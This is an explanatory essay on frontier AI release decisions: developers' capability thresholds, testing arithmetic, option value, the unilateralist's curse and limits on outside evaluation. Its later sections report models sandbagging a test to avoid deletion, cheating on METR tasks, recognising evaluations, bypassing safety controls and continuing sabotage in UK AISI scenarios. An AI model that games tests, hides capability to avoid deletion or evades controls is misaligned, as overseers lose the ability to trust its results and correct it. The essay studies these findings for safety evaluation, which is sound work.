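Because risk estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to help set capability thresholds but not determine them on their own. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if the estimates improved. The SaferAI team's work on cyberattacks, published a year and a half later, is an early step toward better estimates.

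### Where five developers draw the line

The table below compares the thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's framework, and the framework adopted in June by xAI (2026), the developer of the Grok models.

| Developer | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons; or replaces the rare experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones | No threshold | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
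| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help with known weapons. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without human help | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack | High: is worth a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
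| Google | Helps groups with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially sped up AI progress; or could replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| Meta | Could substantially contribute to a listed scenario, such as a small, less skilled group succeeding at complex laboratory work | Could substantially contribute to a listed scenario, such as finding and exploiting flaws that would take experts a month or more | No separate threshold, but a scenario in which new abilities emerge faster than Meta can test them |
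| xAI | None published | None published | None published |

Anthropic's doubling refers to the pace of progress. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple over a year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the pace, two years' progress happens in one, so the gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Someone still has to judge whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic also clarified in July that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace the same. It wants to detect when progress speeds up sharply, which could be well after AI has begun to do most of the research.

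Small differences in wording could decide which company has to act first. A system that could replace every researcher, but at four times the cost, would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's. OpenAI's High threshold is much lower than either. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released publicly after finding that it met this threshold, according to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

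The biological thresholds depend on judgement. Testers have to decide what counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help, and the companies measure that help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, Google compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for new weapons, compares it with the best AI models of 2023. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

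OpenAI puts numbers on how bad a harm has to be. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the bar lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. But none of the five companies publishes the highest probability of such a harm that it will accept, which a risk threshold also needs. Google writes of reducing risk to "an acceptable level". xAI refers to risk tiers and acceptance criteria without publishing them, and describes its final decision as "an overall judgment". With rules this vague, an outsider could hardly show that any release had broken them.

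A numerical limit doesn't help much if it is set on the wrong measure. In 2025 xAI required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. ailabwatch, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. That seems right, since a model could be honest in conversation 60% of the time and still sabotage its developer's systems. The 2026 framework no longer contains the limit, but xAI has not published a better one.

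OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late November 2026, proposes that developers agree on capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text (lower is better). Before going past a threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. Perplexity is far easier to measure than risk, and harder to dispute once companies have agreed on the text used to measure it. But it reflects general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help someone make a weapon. It would be more useful as a trigger for closer testing, which is the role Koessler and colleagues give to the computing power used in training.

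### Who has to prove what

Even a precise threshold doesn't determine what a company should do when testers can't tell whether a model has crossed it. The company can wait to act until someone has shown the danger, or it can act unless someone has ruled the danger out.

Under these rules, two companies could read the laboratory trial of novices correctly and still make different decisions. In the trial, AI's effect on success could be placed only between 0.74 and 2.6 times. If both companies had set their threshold at 1.5, the result would neither show that the models exceed it nor rule that out, because the range extends well below and well above 1.5. A company that acts only when danger is shown would therefore launch, while a company that acts unless danger is ruled out would add safeguards or wait.

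A larger trial would narrow the range, but perhaps not enough. By a rough calculation, if AI made no difference, a trial of about 370 people would have an even chance of ruling out an effect of 1.5. If the real effect were 1.4, the trial would need nearly 13,000 people for the same chance. A company can therefore be unable for a long time to show that risk is either low or high, especially with models close to the threshold.

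Probabilities lead to the same problem. Suppose a company wants to be 95% sure, whether it has to show that a model has a dangerous ability or that it lacks one. In the earlier phishing example, a pass raised the chance of a dangerous ability to 67% and a failure would have lowered it to just over 5%, so neither result would have made the company 95% sure. The company would need three passes on independent tests to demonstrate the ability, or two failures to rule it out.

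Under either rule, a change in the estimate within the range of 5% to 95% does not affect the decision. If the estimated chance of a dangerous ability rose from 10% to 90%, an executive would do the same thing she would have done before. She would be following the policy, though an observer might think she was discounting the estimate.

A better rule would depend on how bad each mistake is. If holding back a safe model is as bad as releasing a dangerous one, the company should hold a model back once the danger is more likely than not. Waiting until the danger is 95% certain makes sense only if a needless delay is 19 times as bad as a dangerous release (0.95 ÷ 0.05), while holding back at 5% makes sense if the reverse is true. Delays can be expensive and keep useful tools from people, but it is hard to see how a few weeks' delay could be 19 times as bad as giving terrorists real help with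 a biological weapon.

OpenAI acted on Astra before it knew whether the model met the Critical threshold, which put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company was restricting Astra's access to networks and monitoring all its work as an agent. More than three weeks later, OpenAI published much stronger evidence, including that Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into a working attack. If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it could have gone more than three weeks without the extra controls.

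OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for monitoring at roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models. The precaution also delayed a significant number of Astra projects until staff had moved them to more secure systems.

Google applies different standards of proof in the same document. A model reaches the biological threshold if it *provides* dangerous help, but it reaches a lower-level threshold for stealth if Google "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. An inconclusive result could therefore count as reaching the stealth threshold but not the biological one. Google partly makes up for this with alert thresholds, which prompt a closer look before a model reaches the main biological threshold.

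Anthropic has relaxed its requirement to show that a model is safe. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, it had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold. Under the current version, its Risk Reports discuss whether the company believes a model has crossed one. For models that have, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. It does not commit to meeting this standard in all cases if other developers don't, because less careful rivals might continue anyway. It does commit to meeting it in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

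### Limits that rest on failure records

AI researchers often look to older industries for guidance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management standards in AI and in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Nuclear and aviation regulators publish risk probabilities, which AI developers leave out.

Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

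An AI developer could copy this middle band by requiring extra safeguards for models that are neither clearly safe nor clearly dangerous. It would have to use the band differently, though, because the British rule is for risks that engineers estimate to be moderate, and an AI developer often can't tell whether a risk is high, moderate or low.

Aviation regulators worked out their limit from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once every million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them, or one every ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and they limited each to a hundredth of that rate, or one every billion flight-hours.

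To be 95% sure that a failure happens less than once in a billion flight-hours, an airline would need about three billion flight-hours without one. That is impractical, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of individual components. If two pumps each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. A manufacturer can measure how often a pump fails on a test bench and then in service, where the same type of aircraft may fly for decades. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since a fire or a shared design flaw could disable both pumps at once.

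AI developers can also measure the reliability of some parts of their systems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Unlike a pump, however, a model faces opponents who are trying to make it fail. If each trick has an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tries ten has a 59% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it. Other safeguards may still stop the attacker, but their failure rates can't just be multiplied, because a request worded to get past the model may get past the filter too. Developers also replace their leading models within months, so one model's record may be of little use in predicting the next one's.

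Developers also cannot start from an accident record, as the aviation regulators did. OpenAI and Meta deliberately focus on harms that nobody could yet cause at the same scale or cost without advanced AI. OpenAI accepts that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred. Common kinds of cyberattack do have an incident record, so a numerical limit for them would have firmer support.

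## Weighing a release that cannot be undone

A company without a long failure record can still work out how much risk a particular release justifies, if it puts rough figures on what people stand to gain and lose. The simplest method is to compare averages. Over many similar releases, the average result, or expected value, would be:

expected value of releasing = benefit − (probability of harm × loss)

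The company should release the model when the probability of the loss is below the benefit divided by the size of the loss.

Suppose a new model would bring $1 billion in benefits but also cause $50 billion in losses if it turned out to be dangerous. Testers put the chance of that at 5%. The expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = $2.5 billion, so releasing the model now has an expected value of −$1.5 billion, which is worse than the 0 from never releasing it. The company would break even at a 2% chance of danger (1 ÷ 50).

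These figures are invented. For simplicity, the example assumes that a dangerous model always causes the full loss, so the capability estimate and the risk estimate are the same number. The rule also treats a 5% chance of losing $50 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $2.5 billion, though most people would be more cautious.

### Adding a test

The company can also delay the release to run one more test. Suppose the test catches 80% of dangerous models, wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and costs $0.05 billion in delay. The company releases only if the model passes.

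Out of 1,000 such models, 950 are safe, and 855 of those pass. The other 50 are dangerous, and 10 of those pass. The company releases 865 models and causes 10 disasters. Averaged over all 1,000 models, the benefit is $0.865 billion per model. Subtracting $0.5 billion in losses (0.01 × 50) and $0.05 billion for the delay leaves a net gain of $0.315 billion per model.

The test is valuable because its result changes the decision. A pass lowers the chance of danger to 1.2%, below the 2% limit, while a failure raises it to 30%. The test is worthwhile as long as the delay costs less than $0.365 billion. A second test might also be worthwhile. If it were as good as the first and its errors were independent, requiring a model to pass both would raise the expected value to $0.578 billion. Requiring a third pass would lower it to $0.541 billion, because too many safe models would fail. A second test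 that misses the same dangerous models as the first would add little except delay.

Some tests can't change the decision. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides when testers send a model a fixed set of prompts and count the harmful answers. Suppose a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable model to one in 2,000. After 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the chance that the model in the example is dangerous would fall only from 5% to 3.9%. The company would hold the model back whether it passed or failed.

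By the same formula, lowering the chance that the model is dangerous to below 2% would take about 1,900 prompts without a harmful answer, or 190,000 if harmful answers were a hundred times rarer. Kaur recommends using tests that better distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones rather than running longer tests. If skilled attackers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack would lower the chance to 0.6%.

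### How much discounting changes the choice

An executive who doesn't accept the testers' 5% will value the options differently. The table gives the expected values in billions of dollars.

| Chance of danger she believes | Release now | Test, then release on a pass | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | +0.90 | +0.83 | Release now |
| 1% | +0.50 | +0.74 | Test |
| 2% | 0 | +0.64 | Test |
| 5% | −1.50 | +0.32 | Test |
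| 10% | −4.00 | −0.22 | Never release |

Skipping the test looks best only if she puts the risk below about 0.4%, a thirteenth of the testers' estimate. If her only options were to release the model now or never, release would look acceptable once she divided their estimate by two and a half. Including the test as an option therefore lets her discount the estimate much further without changing her decision.

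The experiments on advice suggest how a thirteenfold discount could happen. Suppose the executive starts at a 0.1% chance of danger, hears 5% from her testers, and moves 30% of the way towards them. If she does this on an ordinary scale, she ends up at 1.6% and orders the test, but if she thinks in ratios, she reaches only about 0.3% and skips it. If the testers are right, skipping the test costs $1.8 billion on average.

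Suppose instead that the company offers the model as a service, and a recall would cut the loss from $50 billion to $10 billion. If the chance of that loss is 5%, releasing now is worth $0.5 billion and testing first is worth $0.715 billion. Skipping the test is now the better choice if the chance is below about 2.1%, up from 0.4%, so dividing the 5% estimate by 2.5 is enough to make the company skip it. Discounting the estimate is therefore more likely to change the decision than when the release cannot be undone, but it costs much less when it does.

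The $10 billion figure depends on someone noticing the harm quickly. Anthropic's contractors used its models for eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, so a company shouldn't assume it will notice quickly.

### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of keeping a decision open long before AI developers faced release decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can justify restricting an activity. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument using land that its owner can develop now, later or never. Development can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still develop the land next year, when she knows more about what it is worth wild.

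The option value is what she gains from being able to choose after learning:

option value = average of the best choice in each case − best choice on average

The value of learning more before deciding can't be negative, because an owner can always ignore what she learns and do what she would have done anyway. This value also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so someone who cares only about average outcomes should still give something up for it.

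If the company in the example could find out for certain whether its model was dangerous, it would release the model in the 95% of cases where it was safe, for an average gain of $0.95 billion. If it learned nothing, its best choice would be not to release, which is worth $0. The option value is therefore $0.95 billion, and the imperfect test provides $0.365 billion of that before subtracting the cost of delay. Publishing the weights gives up the option permanently, while running the model as a service preserves part of it. This is a reason to run a model as a service for some time before publishing its weights, even if the company expects to publish them eventually.

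Option value also explains when the spread of an estimate should matter to an executive. Two teams might both report 5%. The first thinks the danger depends on something nobody can find out before launch. The second thinks the chance is either 1% or 25%, with odds of five to one in favour of 1%, and that a month of study would show which. If the company has to decide today, releasing either model is worth −$1.5 billion. Waiting gains nothing for the first team's model. For the second team's model, the company can wait for the study and release only if the chance is 1%. That would happen five times out of six, for an average gain of about $0.42 billion before the cost of the delay.

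A wide range is therefore a reason to wait only if waiting would narrow it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, makes the same point and adds that waiting can do damage, since the planet keeps warming if governments postpone action on global warming to study it. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, whether an AI release could cause a loss of $5 billion or $500 billion may matter more than the option value of waiting.

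Some harms may not show up in any test before launch. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, they learn little by delaying and would find the problems sooner with faster adoption. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his work, gives misinformation and disruption to education as examples. Learning from real use, like shutting off a misused service, works for harms that build up gradually but not for an engineered epidemic.

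Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that gradual adoption is best when society can learn about the risks over time. A restricted release fits both arguments fairly well, since the company learns from real use while few people have the model. But it will learn mostly about the people it selected, and vetted security experts are unlikely to use the model as criminals would.

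*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing for safety research early in a model's development with pausing later. Stronger models may make the research more productive, and findings about early models may go out of date. But a company that waits has less protection during the earlier stages, so pausing later is better only if the extra protection it provides outweighs the added risk from waiting.

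### When one developer is enough

The discussion so far has assumed that one company decides alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who can each take the same step and who all want what is best for everyone. Each person estimates the value of the step with some error. Because any one of them can go ahead, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

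Suppose four developers have models like the one in the example and are each deciding whether to publish the weights. The true value of releasing any of these models is −$1.5 billion, and the developers' estimates of it have independent errors with a standard deviation of $1.5 billion. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that release is worthwhile, even if none of them is reckless or biased. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With ten developers it is 82%. The highest estimate becomes less accurate as the group grows, even though the average estimate improves.

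This calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent. If all four relied on the same flawed test, they would all make the same mistake, and the chance would stay at 16%. Real developers use some of the same benchmarks and read each other's system cards, so the true chance is probably between 16% and the figure for independent errors. The argument also fits open weights better than services, because one set of published weights can give everyone the capability, while three companies that hold back their services still limit access somewhat.

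Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. One way is to require a higher estimated value before acting. In their model, where good and bad initiatives are equally common, each of four people should go ahead only if the estimated value is at least one standard deviation above zero. The group could also pool its evidence or vote. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly stopped certain genetic experiments until a conference at Asilomar in California could agree on safety guidelines.

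A vote among AI developers could exclude people who thought the technology was too dangerous, a flaw that Bostrom and colleagues anticipate. Those people may never have acquired the ability to release it, which would leave the vote to companies that chose to build a dangerous model.

There is also a historical objection to conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that universal conformity might not have improved history, a point that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have made some extra boldness useful in the past. The objection seems weakest where the possible loss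 is far larger than the possible gain, as in the example, where it would take 50 good releases to make up for one disaster.

### Who bears the loss?

The calculations so far count everyone's gains and losses, but a company may count only its own. Suppose it receives the whole $1 billion benefit but bears 5% of the loss, because the victims of an attack can't trace it to the model or because the damage exceeds what the company owns. Releasing now is then worth $0.875 billion to the company, and testing first is worth $0.79 billion. Its executives will skip the test even if they believe the 5% risk estimate. With these numbers, they will skip it whenever the company bears less than about 9% of the loss.

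From outside, this looks exactly like discounting, but liability for the damage might correct it, while better calibration would not. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise find that companies adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes. The bias is smaller when most of the benefits also go to other people. A company that received 5% of the benefits and bore 5% of the losses and of the harm from delay would make the same choice as someone who counted all of them.

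Other losses are hard to put a dollar figure on, partly because nobody can list every possible disaster, a problem that Carpenter and colleagues try to reduce. If the loss in the example were $50 trillion, the break-even probability would fall from 2% to 0.002%. At an estimate of 5%, a test would be worthwhile only if it caught more than 99.97% of dangerous models, and nobody could demonstrate such accuracy without thousands of dangerous models to try it on. The arithmetic still shows that the company shouldn't release the model, but it can no longer show how much testing would be enough. Multiplying a guess by an enormous number gives an answer that looks more precise than it is.

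### Defenders and rivals

Withholding a model also harms people if defenders could have used it. *The Oracle's Gambit* reports that Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 security flaws in its Firefox browser. The paper describes a game between a company that chooses when each side gets a new model, a defender who wants to fix software flaws, and an attacker who wants to exploit them. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a fix, and then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it.

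Because the defender's path is longer, giving both sides a better model at the same time helps the defender very little. In the simulations, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round as the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. The rate fell to 0.26 when the defender got Mythos Preview first and the attacker still had an older model. When the researchers varied the models' abilities within the range of their estimates, giving defenders a head start was the best policy in 80–95% of cases.

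The calculated head start for Mythos Preview was about 24 weeks, but it depends on an assumed cost of delay, so nobody should treat it as a recommendation. More importantly, the game assumes that attackers can't get the new model early. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption and calculates the chance that defenders put the model to use before attackers obtain a substitute:

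chance of a head start = *d* ÷ (*d* + *a*) × (1 − *e* to the power of −(*d* + *a*)*t*)

Here *d* is the yearly rate at which defenders deploy the model, *a* is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *t* is the length of the head start in years. If defenders take about five months on average and attackers just over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders take two years and attackers three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and a longer head start barely improves the odds.

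The same reasoning applies to rivals. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, the marginal risk may be small. Suppose 90% of the expected loss would occur anyway. The release then adds only $0.25 billion in expected losses, and going ahead looks worth $0.75 billion, slightly less than the $0.765 billion from testing first. But every company can make this calculation about the others. Four companies that would each have held back alone may all release because each correctly expects the others to. Companies do cite competition in this way, so it matters whether a rival's release is certain or whether the company assumes it because it wants to release.

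Commey points out that withholding a model delays only people who have no other route to a similar capability. A state agency may steal a model or build its own, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software may have to wait. A petty criminal may also have to wait, so a public release helps both the volunteer and the criminal. To compare these effects, Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. But the share for controlled access rose from 8% to 32% when he widened the range of assumptions, so the percentages are weak evidence of which policy is usually right. They do show that the argument "someone else will release it" doesn't settle whether to release a model, because it leaves open who would get the capability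 sooner.

### Should precaution override the arithmetic?

A precautionary rule would restrict a company even when its own estimates favour a release. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace the precautionary principle to international agreements from the mid-1980s onwards. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the principle to AI and discusses whether it requires governments to regulate or only permits them to, and how much weight costs and benefits should have.

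The example supports a modest rule, such as "no release without a passed test". Even if the model were certainly safe, this rule would cost only $0.15 billion on average: $0.05 billion from the delay and $0.1 billion because one safe model in ten fails the test. If the testers' 5% estimate is right, the rule saves $1.8 billion compared with an immediate release. It also works when an executive discounts the estimate or her company doesn't bear the loss, which is when her own calculation is least reliable.

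A stricter rule, such as "no release until the company has ruled out any danger", is harder to defend. No test in the example could rule out all danger, so the company would give up an expected $0.315 billion with every such model. Defenders would also go without the model while attackers looked for substitutes. A rule against irreversible harm also needs a definition of "irreversible". Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. A company could avoid this problem by naming the specific acts the rule covers, such as publishing weights.

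Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most radical case against precaution, though it concerns AI far beyond human ability, not the release of an ordinary new model. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. Waiting is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people die every day. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, launching it increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40 ÷ 1,400).

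That limit depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also leaves out people not yet born, as Bostrom makes clear, and extinction would prevent them from ever living. Haggstrom says in *Full speed ahead* that the acceleration Bostrom's paper favours is abhorrent in present circumstances.

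Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The length of the pause depends on how fast safety improves. If it improves very quickly, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, waiting usually gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. The longest waits make sense at rates in between, when each further month still makes the launch noticeably safer.

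## How much can be learned before the launch date

Waiting is only useful if testers can learn something in the extra time, and developers have sometimes given them very little time. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. In 2024, The Washington Post reported that the company had compressed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that staff and outside groups now got just days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the model they were testing as o3, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less.

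These accounts come from insiders, and the drop from six months to a few days probably overstates how much testing was lost. By 2025 OpenAI could rerun automated tests that it had to invent for GPT-4, although automated tests were always the quick part of the work.

### What outside testers got in 2026

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that their developers did not intend. It received an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, according to a passage from the system card that Ivanov quotes in a forum post. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo got the first copy. Apollo's *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. The model recognised tests so often that Apollo did not think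 it could judge the model's behaviour properly.

According to Anthropic, METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before the model's release in September. METR ran three tests but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR called its assessment preliminary. It would have had a limited chance of finding out if Anthropic had misjudged its own model.

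Outside testers also depend on developers for permission to publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. The review did not change METR's conclusions, and METR understood it to be about trade secrets. But METR warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on unpublished information. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free use of their models, as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses.

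There seems to be no public figure for how long the British government's AI Security Institute or its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had with any 2026 model before its release. A US order now asks developers for up to 30 days of early access, about twice as long as METR had with Mythos 5.1.

### Where the time goes

Someone has to build the tests first. Anthropic uses a biological design challenge from the company Dyno Therapeutics, which has given the same challenge to 57 people since 2018. Their scores are needed to judge whether a model's score is impressive, and no one could recruit and test such a group in ten days. Tests can also stop being useful. Anthropic plans to drop one that asks models to design DNA fragments that get past order screening, because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory.

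Testers then have to get the model's best performance. Anthropic's staff read failed attempts and rewrite the instructions to fix what went wrong, sometimes over several rounds. Giving the model more time can also change the result. Zvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that on two tests of hacking ability, Claude Opus 5 kept close to the stronger Mythos 5 when both had two hours but fell behind when they had six. A tester with time only for the two-hour version would have thought the two models nearly equal.

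Scoring can take as long as testing. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and the general trend.

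Trials with people take even longer. The laboratory trial of novices used models from mid-2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex.

Developers can gain some time before launch by starting trials on an early copy of the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its expert exercises and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot, then used automated tests to check that the final version had similar abilities. This is reasonable when the two versions differ little, but with Mythos 5.1 the difference affected the most important evidence. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed for new biological weapons, largely because biologists found its ideas unoriginal and its judgement poor. But the biologists had used an early version without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspects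 that these weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so its conclusion may well be right, but it said the mismatch modestly lowered its confidence.

Repeating the exercises on the final version would have removed this doubt but delayed the launch. If developers kept improving the model in the meantime, they would need to repeat the exercises again.

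### What a clean result can prove

Suppose testers run a model many times and never see it do anything dangerous. There is a simple formula for how reassured they should be. If the true chance of a dangerous result is *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. The probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ for small *p*. This equals 0.05 when *np* is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

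| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 tasks can matter for a model that many people use, because a model that carries out a million tasks a day would produce a hundred cases daily. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls or launching helper programs with permission checks turned off in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored exchanges. A test of 300 trials would have had at most a 3% chance of containing even one such case, assuming that the model behaved the same way in tests as in use.

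A developer could run 30,000 six-hour trials in two weeks by running about 540 copies of the model at once. Checking the trials is harder. At five minutes per trial, 31 people would need all ten of METR's business days to check them, so developers often have another AI model grade the trials. If the grader misses a random fifth of the failures, the bound rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*, which is tolerable. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test provides no bound on that kind, however many trials there are.

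The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. Testers may write 30 prompts and run each ten times. If the model handles a prompt safely once, it will probably do so again, so repeats add less information than new prompts would. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of runs per prompt and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials count as only about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.5%.

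The bound also describes only the mix of requests that the testers thought of, not what a persistent attacker would try.

All the trials can also share a flaw if the model deliberately changes its behaviour during tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test would pass 30,000 trials as easily as 300. According to Apollo's list, Muse Spark, a 2026 Meta model, recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before.

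The problem also affects government testers. UK AISI tested whether models acting as researchers inside an AI company would continue acts of sabotage. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute asks readers to interpret the results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise tests and its scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. The score of zero needs the most caution, since it could result from either good behaviour or recognising the test.

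### When models outgrow the tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer shows how capable they are. On a virology test where experts average 22%, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. Such a score can show that a model may have crossed a lower threshold, but not how far it is from a higher one. Recent models have also beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic did not run those tests on Mythos 5.1.

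In April, Anthropic wrote that it was left with two weaker kinds of evidence about Mythos Preview: performance trends, which are noisy and backward-looking, and reports from its own staff, which are subjective. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

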